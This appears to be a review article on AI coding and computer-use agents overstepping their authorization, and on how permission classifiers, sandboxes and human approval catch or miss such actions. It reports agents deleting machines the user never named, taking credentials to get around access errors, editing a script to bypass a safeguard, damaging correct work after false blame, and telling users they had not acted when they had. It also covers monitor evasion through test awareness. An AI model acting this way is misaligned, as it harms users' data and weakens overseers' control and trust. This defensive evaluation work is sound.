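In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone. In another case, a job on a remote machine couldn't read its files in the cloud. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running, so Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. The PocketOS agent had similarly used a token from an unrelated file.

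The simulated user's conflicting edits would not have taught Sol to avoid either action. In the first case, the user wanted different machines deleted. In the second, Sol destroyed nothing, but it gained access that could have made a later mistake much worse.

OpenAI attributes this behavior to overeagerness and to a loose reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings was partly responsible, and found that the effect could be stronger when the instructions emphasized persistence. Users want an agent that keeps trying when a command fails, but such an agent may also look for a way around a restriction.

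### A large improvement with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better on the company's tests. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers gave models tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome, with and without the written confirmation policy that users get by default.

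| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

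Some categories have higher rates than the total, presumably because each category counts only the tasks that test for it.

Destructive actions disappeared from Astra's results, but they were already rare in this test. The remaining failures were mostly payments and disclosures, which are harder to undo than many deletions. The written policy alone also cut Sol's total by more than half. It made little difference for Astra, which suggests that training had already taught the model most of what the policy requires.

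OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a still larger difference on the company's internal computer use safety benchmark. Sol caused misaligned outcomes in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%. OpenAI also measured rates of 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.3% for Claude Fable 5. All the models ran in the same simple setup, without the extra protections that OpenAI's customers normally have. However, OpenAI both chose the tasks, which were meant to provoke misbehavior, and designed Astra's training, so Astra may have been better prepared than its rivals for this kind of test.

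OpenAI built other tests after Astra had finished training, so they are better evidence that the model's caution carries over to new situations. In one, the agent meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of attempts. Astra did so less often, but still ignored the intent of the restriction in 19% of attempts. Most of these situations had low stakes.

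OpenAI also repeated its simulation of internal coding work, this time with 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses at level 3 or above and 34 of Astra's, but it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it edited a deployment script to make an exception to a safeguard that was blocking the user's request. Neither action destroyed anything, but an agent that takes credentials without permission can do more damage when it makes a mistake.

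The fall from 73 flags to 34 may overstate the improvement for two reasons. First, the monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's bad behavior. Second, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and a model that suspects a test may be more careful. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, but a model can also suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were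 not substantial evidence either way.

The wording of a task still makes a large difference. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules forbade it more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500. Qu and colleagues had similarly found that Claude Code overstepped more often when the prompt didn't state what the user had consented to.

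Violations also become more common in longer assignments. OpenAI tested Astra in "dots", its always-on agents, by giving them a series of tasks with changing limits that the user didn't always state. Moderate violations occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. Typical violations were carrying information from one task into another or editing a shared document. None of the runs had a severe outcome.

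### Do agents know when not to act?

A good test of restraint must also penalize needless refusals. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks, where the two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail. The agent should go ahead with one version, but in the other the detail gives it a reason to refuse or ask a question, such as missing information, a contradiction or a broken tool. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and acting at random scores at most 25%.

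None of the 17 models reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but they failed in different ways:

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should not | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two models have almost the same overall score, but an operator who fears irreversible harm would probably prefer Opus 4.7, because it was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting.

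The models were no more careful in tasks that involved changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They correctly held back in 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. This is a serious weakness because a user can discard a wrong report but may be unable to reverse a wrong payment.

Agents often failed despite having the information they needed. Some tasks revealed the problem only after work had begun, and in 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output and continued anyway. In other cases, the agent acted before checking. One task asked for a flight to be canceled and rebooked under contradictory conditions, and seven models canceled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. If they had pointed it out first, the traveler would have kept the seat.

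Liu and colleagues tested models only up to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so newer ones may do better, though progress between the tested generations was uneven. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more accurately, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back.

### Agents that damage correct work when blamed

The simulated user in OpenAI's training makes edits, but real users also complain, sometimes wrongly. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when someone blames the agents' correct work for a problem it didn't cause.

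The researchers built 365 tasks. In some, the agent takes over finished work along with records that explain it. In others, the agent does the work itself. In both cases, it then receives a false accusation, for example in a message from a manager or in the project's own documents. The agent can find evidence that supports the existing work, but the deciding fact is somewhere it can't look, such as another company's dashboard. It should therefore leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The agent can act without anyone's approval. Afterwards, the researchers replay a fixed set of events to see what it has broken.

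In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. No replacement certificate is available, so removing the setting would break the site's secure connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the setting anyway. In the replay, all 60 test connections succeed with the setting and all 60 fail without it.

The table gives results for six of the 14 models, which all ran in Claude Code. The last column is the average share of replayed events that failed, counting undamaged runs as zero.

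| Model | Runs with damage | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% | 18.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 39.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.1% | 47.4% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the average harm in a damaging run. For Sol this is about 82%, so when it did damage, it usually broke most of what the researchers checked. Sol had scored 0.83 on OpenAI's test of avoiding overwrites. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that a model that has learned to respect a user's edits can still do damage when a user blames it.

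Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, accepted the blame before doing damage in 95% of its damaging runs. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, cited the evidence that its work was correct before damaging it in nearly three fifths of its damaging runs. Better reasoning doesn't fix this second kind of failure if the reasoning doesn't determine the action.

The source of the accusation also mattered. When it appeared in the project's own documents, agents accepted it and made the damaging change in 39.7% of runs. The surrounding software affected at least some models too. Grok 4.5 did damage in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code but 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding tool. Developers who test a model in one product may therefore learn little about how it behaves in another.

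Mao and colleagues included only false accusations, so an agent that ignored every complaint would have done no damage. That probably doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 5's good result, because it made full use of the available evidence in 93% of its runs. They also designed the tasks to be difficult, so the percentages don't apply to everyday complaints. Some of the damage is reversible. Somebody could restore the certificate setting from the project's history, though visitors would have been unable to connect securely in the meantime.

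### What an average score hides

An average score usually gives every failure the same weight. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an agent that stopped without explaining why failed the task, and so did an agent that moved money it should have left alone. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds. In another 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, the agent acted and then told the user that it had not, which could delay attempts to undo the damage until it was too late. The final score counts all of these the same as a harmless refusal to finish.

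Frequent minor failures can also hide a change in rare severe ones. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, the monitor flagged 19.46% of Sol's responses at levels 1 and 2, and 0.135% at level 3 or above. Astra's figures were 13.62% and 0.063%. If Astra's rate of severe flags had instead been ten times Sol's rate, or 1.35%, the total flag rate would still have fallen from about 19.6% to 15.0%.

Counting severe actions separately, as OpenAI did here, avoids that problem. But level 3 still covers actions ranging from reading Slack messages with a borrowed token to deleting cloud data, so an operator also needs to know which actions make up the 34 flags. A model that deleted ten databases is more dangerous than one whose flags are all for using borrowed tokens, even if it has fewer flags.

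## How well do automatic checks stop a harmful action before it runs?

Automatic gates stop most dangerous actions in tests by the companies that make them, but they do much worse when the user hasn't said what the agent may touch. Anthropic has published the most detail about its gate, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions.

### One command in auto mode

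In the earlier example of cleaning up old branches, the agent might propose `git push origin --delete old-search`, which deletes a branch on the team's shared server. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first compares the command with any rules that the user or their employer has set. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule sends it to the user for approval, and an allow rule usually lets it run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let an agent do almost anything.

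If no rule matches, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the working folder without further review. It sends nearly everything else, including the delete command, to the classifier.

The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the same model rereads the same material and reasons before deciding. It compares the command with a list of forbidden actions, looks for an exception, and checks whether the user authorized this particular action. The delete command should fail the last check because the request was too vague to cover a shared server.

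Claude Code then returns the denial to the agent with a reason, which in most sessions is the name of the rule the command broke. The message also includes an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. The agent might delete only the local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

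The user can overrule many blocks, but only by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. Telling the agent it can force-push isn't enough, because a force-push overwrites a branch's history and the user hasn't said which branch. An approval normally covers a single action.

Users can also set limits in conversation, as Lemkin did with his code freeze. The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block, but it finds the limit by rereading the conversation at every check, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A deny rule still applies after the conversation is shortened.

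### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. For example, an agent that has mistaken a colleague's branch for its own may write that the branch is its own, and the classifier might accept that claim if it received it. Removing the tools' output protects the classifier against instructions planted there. A separate program scans the output and warns the agent if the output looks like an attack.

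Anthropic tested two alternatives. The classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions when it also received the explanations and the output. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

A drawback of the chosen design is that if the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Similarly, the PocketOS agent's request contained a volume's ID but nothing about what the volume held. A classifier might still have blocked that request, because nobody had asked for a deletion.

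Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps by having Claude Code collect facts itself and pass them to the classifier. Claude Code now checks for uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, and checks whether a repository is public before the agent sends code there.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic's engineers tested the classifier on three sets of actions: actions from the everyday work of Anthropic's staff, dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted, and generated attempts to send private data outside.

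| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the fast filter has flagged, and it can unblock them. It can therefore reduce false alarms, but it cannot catch harmful actions that the filter missed, and it may let through some that the filter had caught.

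The 17% miss rate rests on very few cases, about 9 of 52. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $p$ among $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs between

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p = 9/52$, this gives a range of about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, because 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls give a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

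The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had authorized. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent tries to force-push. The classifier detects the force-push but allows it because the user asked for a cleanup, although the user never agreed to overwrite any history. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this error by rewriting the classifier's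 instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

The current requirement that users name the specific danger addresses the same error. Anthropic has also listed some actions, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve, so it doesn't have to judge whether the user consented to them. Anthropic has not repeated the published test on real overeager actions, so outsiders cannot tell how much these changes helped.

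Other tests found lower miss rates. In an experiment by Anthropic, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than human reviewers did. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases before and after Anthropic improved it, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use.

### What these rates mean for a million actions

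How many harmful actions get through depends on how many the agent attempts, as well as on the gate. Suppose agents propose a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. Anthropic's rates would give these results:

| Outcome | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions that run | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | About 85,000 | About 4,000 |
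| Share of blocks that were justified | 0.1% | 2% |

With both stages, 49 of every 50 blocks are false alarms, even though the gate blocks only one harmless action in 250. Dangerous actions are so rare in this example that wrongly blocked harmless actions far outnumber blocked dangerous ones. An employee who investigated each block would soon expect each one to be a false alarm. Auto mode avoids this problem by sending the denial back to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed.

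According to the table, adding the second stage lets about 10 more dangerous actions run but spares the agent about 81,000 interruptions, or nearly 8,000 per dangerous action. If each interruption took ten seconds, using the fast filter alone would waste about 22 hours of agent time for each extra dangerous action it stopped. That delay would be worthwhile to prevent the wiping of a production database, but not the deletion of a scratch file. But with the fast filter alone, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average, so users would soon be approving actions by hand again.

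The same check lets more dangerous actions through when an agent attempts more of them. *SNARE* found that the most overeager combination of coding agent and model overstepped almost 12 times as often as the least overeager one. If one agent attempted 100 dangerous actions per million and another attempted 1,190, a check that misses 17% would let through 17 from the first and about 202 from the second.

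The calculation assumes that the agent tries each dangerous action once. But an agent might respond to a block by trying another dangerous action. If the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is $1 - 0.83^3$, or about 43%. This is a good reason to stop an agent after a few denials. The attempts probably aren't independent, though, since a classifier that has blocked one attempt may well block the next.

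### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a similar gate, but it reviews far fewer actions. Codex runs in a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, for example to reach the internet or change files elsewhere. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

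OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Its 9.7% miss rate is not comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, where the user had often said something that resembled permission. Violations may be easier to recognize in synthetic cases.

The false-alarm rates are also hard to compare, because they depend on which actions are counted. When OpenAI's staff had approved a request to leave the sandbox, the reviewer agreed 99.1% of the time, so it would have refused the other 0.9%. But the seven denials were only 0.07% of all 10,000 actions. Anthropic's rate of 0.4% lies between these two figures, so either company can look better depending on which OpenAI figure is used.

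The reviewers also see different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, both of which Anthropic removes, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks. This access makes it more likely to find out which disk an ID refers to, but also exposes it to the agent's mistaken claims and to planted text.

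OpenAI's design relies heavily on the sandbox, whose boundary determines which actions the reviewer can catch. If the user's only copy of a document is in a folder that the agent may change, the agent can delete it without review. Trębacz and colleagues also write that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that Auto-review shouldn't be treated as a guarantee.

Anthropic commissioned a closer comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tested auto mode and Auto-review on the same 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This doesn't show that auto mode is the better gate, because attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average even with the gate switched off. Without Auto-review, 19.03%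 of attacks succeeded against Sol, so Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would have worked.

### Limits that the user never stated

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates when requests left the agent's limits unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as canceling old computing jobs, restarting services and cleaning up branches. In each task, the user's own jobs or files were next to similar ones that the agent should have left alone.

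The agent attempted 142 actions that went too far, and 115 of them ran, a miss rate of 81.0%. The classifier never reviewed 51 of those 115 because they were edits to files in the working folder. In some tasks, the agent couldn't find the expected command for removing stored objects, so it deleted their entries from a file that listed them. Anthropic lets such edits through because version control normally makes them easy to reverse, but this reasoning fails when a file controls something that is running. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 actions it did review (70.3%).

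Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous. A user whose requests are usually precise should expect fewer misses. But people often write vague requests, and auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's gate approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each gate judged only its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions, while Codex's proposed 84.

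In 132 of the 143 cases, the agent had broken a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. In one case, a user asked the agent to remove old files connected with a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to remove only that user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. It is a little unfair to blame the gate for such a miss, but a colleague could still lose files as a result.

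The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to "alex" and to one named component. They had the gates judge the same actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
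| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Most changes to a gate reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Stating the task's limits reduced both. It also changed the agents' behavior, and they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated. A user may therefore gain more by adding one sentence that states the limits than a company gains by installing a better classifier.

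A stronger reviewing model didn't reliably help. In Codex, it missed 82 of the 84 actions, while the usual model missed 77. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to reduce the misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

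More information about the target helped only when the user's limits were clear. When Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same test, the average miss rate was 58% with the original requests and 62% when the models could also read tool output. Once the limits were stated, adding tool output reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%. For example, tool output may show that a file belongs to a colleague, but this doesn't help a gate that has no information about whether colleagues' files are off limits. The result suggests that Anthropic gives up some accuracy by removing tool output, at least for users who state their limits, though restoring it would weaken the protection against planted instructions.

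The same gate can also give different results on the same actions. Across three rounds with the original requests, Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and then 16 of the same 24 actions. A single test on a few dozen actions therefore only roughly predicts how a gate will behave next time.

### Judging a command by what it does

A gate that reads only a command can't always predict what the command will do. For example, `make clean && make` usually deletes old build files and rebuilds the program, but its effect depends on a separate file called a Makefile. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this same command deletes only the build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

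The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It saves the state of an isolated container, runs the command there without network access, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A reviewing model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason.

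Wu and colleagues compared Caper with existing gates on 682 tasks in which an agent could easily do harm, and on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly destroyed a file. Each of the 102 was paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command.

| Gate | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm with a destructive tool | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
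| CARE, which applies fixed rules first | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper alone | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CARE checks a command's syntax, file paths and origin against fixed rules, and passes unclear cases to a model. Such rules are quick and predictable, but here they had almost no evidence of harm to check, because the harm was in the tool and not in the command. Auto mode had the same problem. The fairest comparison is between the two rows that used Claude Code, since they differed only in the gate. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so the test evaluates auto mode's design more than Anthropic's own classifier.

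Having a model predict the effects was inadequate because the gate blocked too many harmless commands. With predictions, harm fell to 3.9%, but the gate blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With observed effects, harm was 7.8% and the gate blocked 1.0% of the twins. A record of what happened can give the reviewing model better evidence that a command is harmless than a prediction does.

Wu and colleagues also built the tests with destructive tools, which suit their method well. Caper can't undo anything outside its container, so it cuts off the network. Caper could detect that the PocketOS agent was trying to contact Railway, but not that the request would delete a live database. A command can also behave differently the next time it runs.

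### Requiring a known way back

Instead of asking whether an action is authorized, a gate can ask whether anyone knows how to reverse it. For *POLAR*, a person lists in advance how each tool's effects can be undone, and the gate looks for a sequence of undo steps before it lets a call run. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1:

| How the effect can be reversed | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool restores the earlier state | $w$ |
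| Another tool restores it if some condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for most of it | $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| It can't, because the action uses something up | 0 |
| It can't, because the action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here $w$ is the person's confidence in the entry, and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the share that the reversal fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. The whole sequence $\pi$ scores as low as its weakest step $u$:

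$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi}\phi(u)$$

The gate blocks a call if it finds no complete sequence of steps for undoing the change, or if the sequence scores below 0.80. Suppose undoing a change takes two steps. The first scores 0.99, and the second has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, so it scores 0.855. The sequence gets the lower of the two scores, 0.855, so the gate allows the call. If the change also sends an email, the sequence's score falls to zero and the gate blocks the call.

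Anyone can read the list and find the entry that caused a block, which is an advantage over a model's verdict. However, when six models acted as agents in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, the gate improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six agents did better on the airline tasks, but the strongest agents usually did worse. In the shop, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges there because they have outside effects, although customers may legitimately want them.

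It isn't clear that the list of undo steps caused the gains. In one variant for the airline, the gate accepted only exact reversals. The airline's list contained none, so the gate blocked nearly every change, yet this variant gained 0.087, slightly more than the full version's 0.080. Moreover, the score measures how well the agent completed its tasks, not how much harm the gate prevented. Many useful actions, such as paying a bill, can't be undone, so irreversibility is a better reason to review a call than to forbid it.

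### Gates that tell the agent what to change

Blocking a dangerous action often also stops the legitimate task it was part of. A check can avoid this by giving the agent an explanation of what is wrong, as auto mode and Auto-review do. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the blocks.

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give this kind of feedback. Before each tool call, the model either lets the agent proceed, makes it refuse the whole task, or sends the plan back with comments. If the plan is sent back, the agent writes a new one and the model checks it again, up to three times. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. The model should tell the agent to drop the email and finish the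 summary.

Across four agent models and two kinds of planted instruction, the share of successful attacks fell from 74.45% to 10.42%, and the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 28.45% to 68.60%. A stricter gate could stop more attacks, but the agents would complete fewer legitimate tasks. In one setting, another model in the same system reduced successful attacks to 4.24%, but the agent finished only 0.59% of its tasks. With the model that Sun and colleagues trained, 6.05% of attacks succeeded and the agent finished 61.59% of its tasks.

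These tests involved attackers and harmful requests, so they don't show how well such feedback works on overeager actions. In an attack, the gate can separate the user's task from the attacker's instruction. An overeager agent is working on the user's task, so the gate has to determine how far the user's permission extends. Anthropic's classifier makes most of its mistakes in determining this.

The false-accusation study by Mao and colleagues tested a gate on a case closer to this, in which agents damaged correct work in an honest attempt to help. The researchers' gate held back every call that would delete or reverse finished work until the agent cited new evidence that someone could check in the project's files, or until the user confirmed the request a second time. They tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four coding tools, alongside two other measures:

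| Measure | Runs with damage | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.89% | 34.38% |
| A written rule that the agent must find new evidence first | 13.15% | 11.38% |
| The gate on irreversible actions | 11.91% | 9.56% |
| The same gate, active only when the agent seems to be giving in | 10.82% | 8.88% |

The gate prevented about 72% of the damaging runs. Agents still accepted the blame in 23% of runs, but many of them could no longer act on it. The written rule did nearly as well without blocking anything, which is surprising given how often agents in other tests ignored what they had read. Unlike a general instruction to be careful, the rule gave agents a specific condition to meet before they changed anything. An operator can easily use both, and the gate still works when the agent disregards the rule.

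The last version did best, but it relied on signs of giving in that the researchers had defined for their own benchmark. A company would have to build a detector for those signs. All the accusations were false, so the results also don't show how often the gate would delay a necessary repair.

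## Does human approval stop harmful actions?

Human approval stops some harmful actions, but people who review an agent's commands one after another miss most of the dangerous ones. The 1,053 participants in one experiment caught about one in seven dangerous commands. People seem to do better when a request explains what the action will do, though the studies that suggest this were small and used simulated tasks.

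### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran an experiment on human approvals before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

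The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews an agent's actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that they blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
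| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both the classifier and a tester had reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, so commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too.

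Human review can weaken a classifier if people can overrule it. If auto mode had turned each of its 937 blocks into an ordinary prompt, and users had behaved like the testers, about 85% of those commands would have run. A prompt with a clear warning would presumably stop more of them, but the experiment didn't test one.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like **approval fatigue**, in which people stop paying attention because they have already approved so much. Part of the decline could also be because the testers who got through more than 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

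The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. A developer who had spent a year filling that database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results in the post that announced the new default.

The dangerous commands were also obviously dangerous. Overeager actions are often hard to judge because it's unclear what the user meant to allow. The user knows this but the classifier has to infer it, so people might do better relative to the classifier on such actions, though the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

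### What users do with approval prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. They could still be reviewing carefully, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands.

Users form opinions about plans more easily, and may reject a safe plan just because they want a different one. Approving a plan also gives little protection against actions that the plan doesn't mention. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task when it decided to delete a disk, so a plan written at the start would probably not have included the deletion.

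Many users turn off approval prompts for some or all commands. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let some commands run without asking. Some of these rules allowed every Python command. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among OpenAI's staff. One settings file there allowed Codex to start another Codex session with its restrictions turned off.

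*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without review. In 31, the user received a prompt that didn't explain the effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation command, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

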